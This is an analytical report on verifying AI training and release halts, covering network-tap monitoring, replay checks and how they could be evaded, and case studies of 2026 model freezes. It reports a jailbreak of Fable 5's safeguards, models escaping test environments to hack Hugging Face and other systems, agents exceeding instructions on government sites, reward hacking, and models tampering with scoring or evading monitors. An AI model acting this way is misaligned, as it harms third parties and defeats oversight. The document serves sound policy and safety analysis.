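The next measure is to limit data flow between chips. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, and one set of corrections can be as large as the model. In inference, the chips mostly receive questions and return text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of the fast cables between racks of chips at about 400 gigabytes per second and considers caps as low as 100 kilobytes per second for each rack. At that cap, sending a one-terabyte set of corrections would take nearly four months instead of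 2.5 seconds.

Customers who only want text might not notice a cap of 100 kilobytes a second for each rack. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing about 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month, and by late 2025 it had computing capacity equal to roughly three million H100s. If each rack holds a hundred H100s, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for each rack. Google's traffic has grown since May, but three times the May figure would still fit under the cap. The cap would rule out services that send video, however. It would also make loading A take months, so approved weights need a separate fast channel that carries nothing else.

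The inspectors also need a record of what passes through the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching network taps, which compute hashes of the traffic, to every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the traffic but can't alter it afterwards without creating a mismatch with the hashes. The method doesn't require the two sides to find a chip they both trust.

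Later, the inspectors choose parts of the record at random and ask to check them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the owner takes the corresponding traffic into a secure room with no outside connection. Computers there run A again on the same inputs and compare the new outputs with the recorded ones. The inspectors learn only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the outputs matched.

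Checking a random sample of computations keeps the cost down. If one computation in a thousand came from something other than A, 3,000 checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to safety tests. A government cheating in secret has to escape detection every time, so inspectors can deter it without perfect security. The design is meant to add less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

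Replay can confirm that A produced the recorded outputs, but not whether the chips did other work in between. Inspectors can estimate how much computing power and memory A's declared work needed and compare this with what the data centre has. They can also require the owner to wipe the chips' memory regularly and reload A, so that the owner has no time to develop a secret model.

### Technical doubts about inference-only checks

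Reinforcement learning (RL) is the biggest problem because most of its computing power goes to inference, as the model attempts tasks. Data limits that would severely slow pretraining might therefore barely slow RL. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably fail for this reason. It proposes three improvements, any one of which would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms.

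| Improvement | Progress |
|---|---|
| Proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of computing | Probably practical, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version |
| Memory wipes every few minutes | Perhaps impractical; in an initial test by the hardware firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day |
| Replay exact enough to leave less than 0.01% of traffic open to hidden data | Prototypes leave about 1% |

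The author later added a more hopeful note, expecting that developers could produce workable versions of the first and third at short notice. But all three depend on training needing much more communication than inference, and new algorithms could change that. Such algorithms might arrive quickly if powerful AI is already speeding up research when the agreement begins.

Random checks are much weaker if 1% of honest replays fail, as in the last row. Such failures happen because chips don't always produce exactly the same output from the same input. At that rate, 3,000 checks would produce about 30 mismatches even if nobody cheated. Cheating on one computation in a thousand would add about three more, which is well within normal variation. Inspectors would need roughly 110,000 checks to detect it reliably, even if they knew the honest failure rate exactly. They would also have to agree in advance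 on how to investigate a mismatch, because a treaty would not last long if every technical fault led to an accusation of cheating.

Checks inside declared data centres also can't find chips kept elsewhere. Plan A expects 1.5% of chips to be missed, whereas *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a hidden share of 5% plausible. It notes that intelligence agencies' estimates of assets such as tanks and warheads have had a median error of 15%.

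Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to build. According to *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, Amodo Design has divided the remaining engineering into 17 strands. It rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

In the example of Models A and B, regulators allow A's release at the start of month 4, before the draft agreement's 120-day deadline for gathering chips into monitored sites. Unless governments had prepared before the halt, they would have to rely on people in the building, cameras, and measurements of heat and electricity use. If inspectors can't get enough assurance by any method, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. That would also end A's hosted release and return the release-first order to a full halt. A full halt is the easiest state to check, since a data centre with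 its chips off can't train anything.

### Checking for unauthorised use of a withheld model

With the two switches reversed, companies may train B but may not release it. Selling B to the public would be very easy to detect, because people would notice without an inspector having to enter a data centre. The hard part is detecting use that the public never sees, such as employees using B to write the company's software or a government secretly using it to plan cyberattacks.

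Most of the methods for checking inference don't work here. Training needs fast cables between chips, so inspectors can't cap the data flow. B's weights keep changing, so the company would have to submit a new hash for every saved version. B also runs legally all day, because it has to attempt RL tasks and take safety tests. Inspectors who see B writing a program can't tell from the computation alone whether it is doing an exercise or the company's work. They have to read the task and find out what happened to the result.

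*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* ranks secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest kind of violation to catch. A system that could catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training, but a system that catches those two could still miss forbidden uses. Equipment good enough for the release-first order might therefore be inadequate for the training-first order.

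Random checks are also less useful for catching misuse of a withheld model than for catching secret training. Secretly training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which gives inspectors many chances to find a trace, but a withheld model might do serious harm with a single answer. If one in a million of B's tasks is unauthorised, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of including one, and inspectors would need three million for a 95% chance. Limiting the data that leaves the site would protect B's weights but would not stop people from using its work. At 100 kilobytes per second, stealing a terabyte of weights takes almost four months, but sending out a 10-kilobyte program takes a tenth of a second.

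| | Release open, training closed | Training open, release closed |
|---|---|---|
| Main secret violation | Training a stronger model | Using the withheld model |
| Chips needed for a serious violation | Usually thousands, for weeks | Sometimes a few, briefly |
| Limits on data flow between chips | Possible | Impractical, because training needs fast links |
| List of approved weights | Stays fixed | Needs an entry for every saved version |
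| What inspectors have to establish | Which model ran | Which model ran, and for what purpose |
| Main weakness | RL resembles inference | Permitted use resembles forbidden use |

Plan A has to deal with the right-hand column once training resumes, and it does so by letting a great many people watch. It makes logs of researchers' activity public and requires any AI that does AI research to run inside the monitored research sites, under the strictest of three levels of control. A cheat would then have to fool outside experts and rival companies as well as a few overworked auditors. The drawback is that algorithms would leak, which would help anyone with hidden chips. Plan A's very rough guess is that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under this system, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside sealed sites.

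The draft agreement is similarly intrusive about the medium-sized training runs it allows. Before a run can begin, the developer must show the coalition's staff all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Companies would find this much harder to accept than handing over hashes.

Regulators could make a release freeze easier to check by ordering the company to seal B in storage as soon as its training ends. Any later use would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. But this would also prevent anyone from studying B, and studying it is the main reason to train it first.

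### How far easier checking favours release-first

Inspectors have an easier job when release is allowed and training is still halted than the other way round, although they can't yet do it reliably. This favours allowing release first when rival states have to check each other. It matters less when one government halts its own companies, because that government can search internal records and protect employees who report violations. The advantage also depends on models being hosted rather than published for download, since inspectors can't watch everyone who downloads a model.

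The advantage also depends on what A can do. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate a large part of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and they expect those controls to be more invasive. Confirming that a data centre was running A would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also need to know whether anyone was using A to design better training algorithms, so they would have to judge the purpose of each task, which is also what makes B hard to monitor.

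Scher and colleagues wrote this in 2025 and thought their agreement would work if governments adopted it then. Models have become much more capable since, so regulators would need to test how much AI research A can do before relying on inference-only checks. If A can do a lot, the release-first order loses most of its advantage in verification, and a full halt with the chips switched off becomes much easier to check than either half-lifted state.

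## Releases that were frozen and restored in 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back or withdrew frontier models four times. Anthropic chose to do so twice, the US government ordered it once, and OpenAI once agreed to a government request. The developers hosted all the models, so they could withdraw or restore access within hours.

| Models | What stopped | Condition for ending the freeze | Who had access first | Time until general release |
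|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | General release | Stronger safeguards | About 50 organisations doing defensive security work | Nine weeks, and then only for a successor |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | All customer access | Government approval, after a repair and new commitments | Over 100 US companies and agencies, for Mythos 5 | 19 days, for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | General release | Government testing, with no known pass mark | 20 partners | 13 days |
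| New Anthropic models (November) | General release | Better misuse classifiers | Not announced | Still waiting in early December |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it would not make the model generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill could help defenders repair software or criminals break into it. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. The policy therefore didn't determine when the freeze should end either.

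While release was closed, training was still allowed and work inside Anthropic continued. Staff had been using an early version since February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic also kept developing its next models for general access, along with the safeguards they would need.

The first outside users were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners other than Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to reach similar capabilities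 before long, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. On that reasoning, the freeze would lose much of its value once a competitor released a model equally good at hacking.

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, or over 200 a day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme, says that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that almost none of the flaws had a patch yet, complained that Anthropic was withholding the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

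Patching is a serious problem whoever is right about the model, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. If the freeze was meant to give defenders a head start, it would have been sensible to make its end depend on how many flaws had been patched. Anthropic instead tied general release to its own safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on May 28 the company said it had made "swift progress" on them and expected to release models of this class to all customers within weeks. A few days later it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes.

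### The release of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

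The public therefore got a successor to the withheld model, much as it gets Model B at the end of the training-first order. The freeze gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them. It set Fable 5's misuse classifiers to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, which meant blocking many that were probably harmless. An older model, Opus, answered the blocked requests. Fortune (2026) reported that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions ran without Opus, so up to one in twenty included a blocked request.

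Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic still thought someone would probably find one eventually.

### The June 12 directive

Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic received a US export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's other models were unaffected.

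The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. It shut off Mythos 5 even though it knew which organisations were using it, presumably because those organisations also employ foreign nationals. A company can limit a freeze to certain users only if it can already tell them apart from the rest.

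The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Before it was issued, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

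Nothing in Anthropic's accounts of the directive suggests that it limited training. It restricted access to two finished models, and the company trained a new misuse classifier while they were offline. A classifier is much smaller than a frontier model, so this doesn't prove that frontier work continued at full speed. The ban on foreign employees using the two models could also have slowed research that relied on them. But the government left Anthropic free to train a successor while it considered the existing models too dangerous for foreigners to use.

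### How the two models returned

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved it on June 26 for a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after the government lifted the controls on June 30. Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point.

Mythos 5 returned sooner even though it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe for anyone who signed up.

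Anthropic's fix was the new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique and does not show how well the classifier handles others. An attacker could also keep retrying the technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. However, Anthropic could detect dozens of failed attempts through its monitoring, which is part of the reason it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

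The drawback was more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a rate, but when few requests are malicious, even a small increase can produce far more false alarms than there are malicious requests. For example, if one coding request in 10,000 is malicious and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of harmless ones, there are about a hundred extra false alarms for every malicious request. The wrongly blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the programmer gets a weaker model's answer, which is annoying but much better than no answer.

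The repair took about two weeks and required training a small model, so a training limit would need to exempt safety fixes like this one.

Anthropic also had to make promises. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The government could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). These promises are sensible, but because they concern future conduct, an outsider couldn't have used them to predict whether the freeze would end on June 30 or in September.

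### Whether the evidence justified the recall

The government said little in public beyond its fear that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards, so the rest of its case has to be inferred. Fable 5 ran on a model with exceptional hacking skills, and within three days of its launch officials knew of a way past part of its protection. On June 12 they could not be sure how much more of it the same method could bypass. A suspended hosted model can be restored, but the damage from a successful attack on a bank or power grid may be permanent. Amodei had also just endorsed this kind of intervention in principle. Two days before the directive, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards.

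Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers' method gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. The company argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, almost all new releases would stop, since every developer's safeguards have such gaps. It also objected that it had received only verbal evidence before the shutdown.

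Both sides could be right. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have got by starting from the same gap, which officials had reason to fear. The joint review over the following two weeks seems to have settled most of that question. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the model's distinctive hacking abilities. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

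Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Still, if CAISI's view of the old safeguards is reported accurately, it's hard to see why the public had to lose the whole model for 19 days. Suspending it for a few days to examine the report would have been easier to defend, as would one of the milder measures on O'Brien and colleagues' list, such as removing only Fable 5's security-related functions.

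The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
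- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. Regulators could use a scale like this to decide when to freeze a release again as well as when to restore it. People would still argue over the scores, but they would be using the same scale.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, because the administration was still building a system for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

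The limited preview began on June 26 with 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. He also told them that a limited preview was the best way to reach wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the order Anthropic had received. But the request became public only 13 days after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

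That proved a reasonable bet, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The request concerned who could use the model and did not limit the training of its successors. Still, OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from those who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

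OpenAI had promised only that general release would follow within weeks, so outsiders could not tell what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet first. An executive order from earlier in June suggested a time limit, which would protect a company from an endless review. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release.

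### Anthropic's November pause

In late November, Anthropic revealed that it had again stopped general releases of new frontier models, this time without a government order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down, and the pause was one of the steps already taken. According to the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models and had delayed some launches until they were. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

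The pause applied to new models, so customers kept the ones they had. It was separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. By early December, there was no report that Anthropic had lifted the release pause.

If the worry is that people will misuse a stronger model, better misuse classifiers are a sensible exit condition. But Anthropic both sets the standard and decides when it has met it. In June the government and CAISI at least examined the repair. A published target could include the share of attacks the classifiers must stop, the effort testers must put into those attacks and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. Without a limit on false alarms, a company could meet the target by blocking nearly everything.

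Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, internal use and releases through a defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is immature. The June dispute supports Lifland's doubt. A clearer process would have given Anthropic written reasons and a chance to reply, but officials would still have had to decide how worrying the Amazon report was.

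### Restricted access as a first step

Restricted access worked well for putting a dangerous tool to use. Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations, then to about 200, and they found thousands of flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The government also chose to start with restricted access for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and general release of each model, or its safeguarded version, followed within two weeks.

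Limited access was less useful for learning whether general release would be safe. Glasswing's members used a model with fewer safeguards than the public would get, and they used it to defend software. Their nine weeks of work revealed a great deal about what the model could do but little about how well Fable 5's safeguards would withstand people trying to defeat them. The same goes for GPT-5.6. If each of its 20 partners had sent 10,000 requests a day, they would have made 2.6 million requests in 13 days. But officials had picked these partners because they were trustworthy, so even a clean record across that many requests would mostly reflect who the partners were.

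Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report behind the June directive, was a Glasswing partner. If Anthropic had given the partners Fable 5 for a few weeks before launch and asked them to break it, Amazon's researchers might have written the same report before the public depended on the model. Vetted organisations should probably get both versions, the less restricted one for defensive work and the public one to attack. Anthropic has since moved in that direction by promising the US government early access to both new models and their safeguards, and by inviting security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

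In June, American organisations regained Mythos 5 while foreign defenders went without, though many of them protect the same software. Patches for shared software help everyone who installs them, but a hospital in Paris also needs someone to check the programs that only it uses. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason to build up Europe's own AI. A government that uses restricted access to favour its own companies may make other governments less willing to join a halt.

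These cases can't establish how safe restored releases are. By early December, three general releases had followed a freeze or restriction: Fable 5's launch, its return and GPT-5.6's launch. Even if they were independent trials and none ever caused serious harm, the method used earlier for clean tests would give a 95% upper bound of about 63% on the chance that such a release goes badly. They weren't independent, since two involved the same model and all three happened within about a month.

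We also can't know whether withholding Mythos Preview from the general public in April prevented a wave of attacks, or whether criminals could have done little more with it than with other models. Staff used the model throughout, so withholding it did nothing to prevent accidents inside the company. Only the November case combined a release freeze with a known delay in training, and by early December there was no report that Anthropic had ended either. So none of the four cases shows anyone choosing which to lift first.

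## Training halts that were partly lifted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their training more than once in 2026. Customers notice a release freeze because they can't use the hosted model, but outsiders can't see a training halt directly. Most of what they know about these halts comes from the companies' own posts, some of which appeared after the work had restarted.

### What the companies' rules require

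OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from releasing a model that reaches the High level of danger until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Critical rating can therefore delay training and internal use as well as release.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. Staff find this out by testing a model that already exists, so the rule about development tends to take effect late, when the model's weights could already be stolen.

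OpenAI makes these decisions internally, including what counts as "sufficiently." A group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explains less of what happened in 2026. The policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview, and Anthropic presented its training pauses as management decisions too. Its August account of the pauses describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. This approach lets managers act before a model crosses any threshold, but outsiders have no rule for predicting when they will stop or restart training.

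### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face attack

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI first stopped some inference. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause on running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This was a sensible first step because a model with tools can act on other people's computers, whereas a model in pretraining only processes data. The pause also affected training, because in much of RL the model practises with such tools.

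OpenAI soon restored one limited, better-secured way to run code. It then reviewed each remaining computing job, such as a training run or a batch of tests, to decide whether that job could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. The company now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It has also arranged its networks so that one break-in should not open a path to the internet, and it continuously uses its own models to attack these defences.

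OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which helped it gather the evidence it needed for a wider restart. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, so safety work can also be dangerous, and OpenAI was right to put these jobs behind the new controls instead of exempting them.

OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, while staff used smaller training runs and tests to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued. In mid-August many jobs were still waiting, and Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal."

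One condition for restarting was much wider monitoring. OpenAI previously concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now uses small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the job unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep running for an hour if both steps take their full time.

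OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. Work that used to need 100 units of computing now needs 120, so with a fixed number of chips, the company gets about 17% less of it done. Over a year, that equals stopping the monitored work for two months, so the monitoring could slow OpenAI down more than the two-week pause did.

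### Astra from warning to release

While OpenAI was securing its research clusters, it was also preparing Astra, a new model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Securing the clusters soon became part of preparing Astra, because a model with its hacking skills needed the same protections during training.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
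| August 18 | Announced the two-week RL pause, by then over, and said the largest RL run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large RL run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development. OpenAI read this rule cautiously and applied it while the model's rating was still in doubt.

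The largest run almost certainly resumed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused" once the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. That order seems backwards, since the largest run presumably carries the most risk. Perhaps each run needed its own engineering work and OpenAI started with the most valuable one.

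OpenAI had been holding back the larger runs for future versions of Astra, so in the earlier example Astra is Model A and its future versions are Model B. OpenAI resumed training B six days before it released A to the general public, which makes this a very brief case of the training-first order. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the general release to Thursday, September 3, so OpenAI had no experience of general public use of Astra when it restarted the run. The company resumed each part when it thought that part's safeguards were ready, and doesn't seem to have chosen the order on principle.

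The evidence for releasing Astra came from tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack, in which a model could try to hack a planted target instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to hack the target in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did. By the 3/*n* rule, even if Astra made no attempts in 100 such tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI acknowledges there that models may recognise that they are being tested.

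These results are weaker evidence about the restarted run than about the release, because the largest RL run OpenAI had planned could change Astra's dispositions considerably. The smaller runs in August gave the company some evidence about how further training would change its models. Waiting for a few weeks of monitored public use would have provided more, but it would have left chips idle and delayed the successor.

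OpenAI also concluded from later testing that the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, customers were using better-guarded models than the company's own researchers were, and that is the weak point of resuming training before release.

### OpenAI's second halt

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while collecting information from US government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The incidents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information.

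The second halt came four weeks after the large run restarted. OpenAI was still reviewing the summer's incidents in late September, so it had restarted the run without a full account of them. A company can meet an exit condition built around the last known failure while its logs still contain unreviewed evidence of another. Before a restart, it would make sense to search past activity for similar behaviour as well as to secure future activity.

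OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Repeated short halts fit the argument for alternating small steps better than one long halt does. But that argument also relied on gates that developers and regulators know in advance, and here the gate was OpenAI's own confidence.

### Anthropic's pauses in reinforcement learning

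Anthropic's halts in RL were narrower because they mostly concerned the tasks its models train on. An RL environment is a practice task with a scoring system. If a model can score well without doing the task, training rewards it for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic saw signs of this in Mythos Preview, which had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the weights.

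By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing RL environments faster than the company could check them. The company had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such training can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them.

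A freeze on changes is not a halt on RL, and Anthropic does not describe it as one. The freeze had an unusually clear exit condition, since every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run. However, the certificates' reliability depended on the checking, and Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

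To see how much bad environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before that training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is a good argument for selective halts, since removing the worst environments might bring much of the safety benefit of stopping RL altogether. But the experiment used only hackable environments. Ordinary training mixes them with many sound ones, so the effect there could be much smaller.

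The summer pause followed security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments for those models for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. During evaluations, the classifier blocks suspicious actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a human. This is stricter than giving staff half an hour to investigate.

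Anthropic modified the classifier for RL to reduce the incentive to evade it. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid detection instead of the bad behaviour. By August 31, cyber evaluations and most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated classifier.

The Axios headline that Anthropic had paused "some AI training" was accurate, but readers could easily imagine a much larger pause. Reports of a general training pause went beyond the company's own account. Anthropic reported no halt in pretraining that summer, and the RL it stopped was a higher-risk part of its training.

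The company had moved people away from frontier work in the spring, though. It assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer. Reassigning staff slows development without shutting down any chips, and it gives people who want to return to training a reason to finish the safety work.

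### The delayed pretraining run

Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the main passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, particularly in protecting the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay.

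To guard against theft, delaying pretraining makes more sense than delaying release, because there are no new weights to steal until pretraining begins. Anthropic's plans include setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company has also moved more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Over six weeks, that amounts to more than eleven person-years of work.

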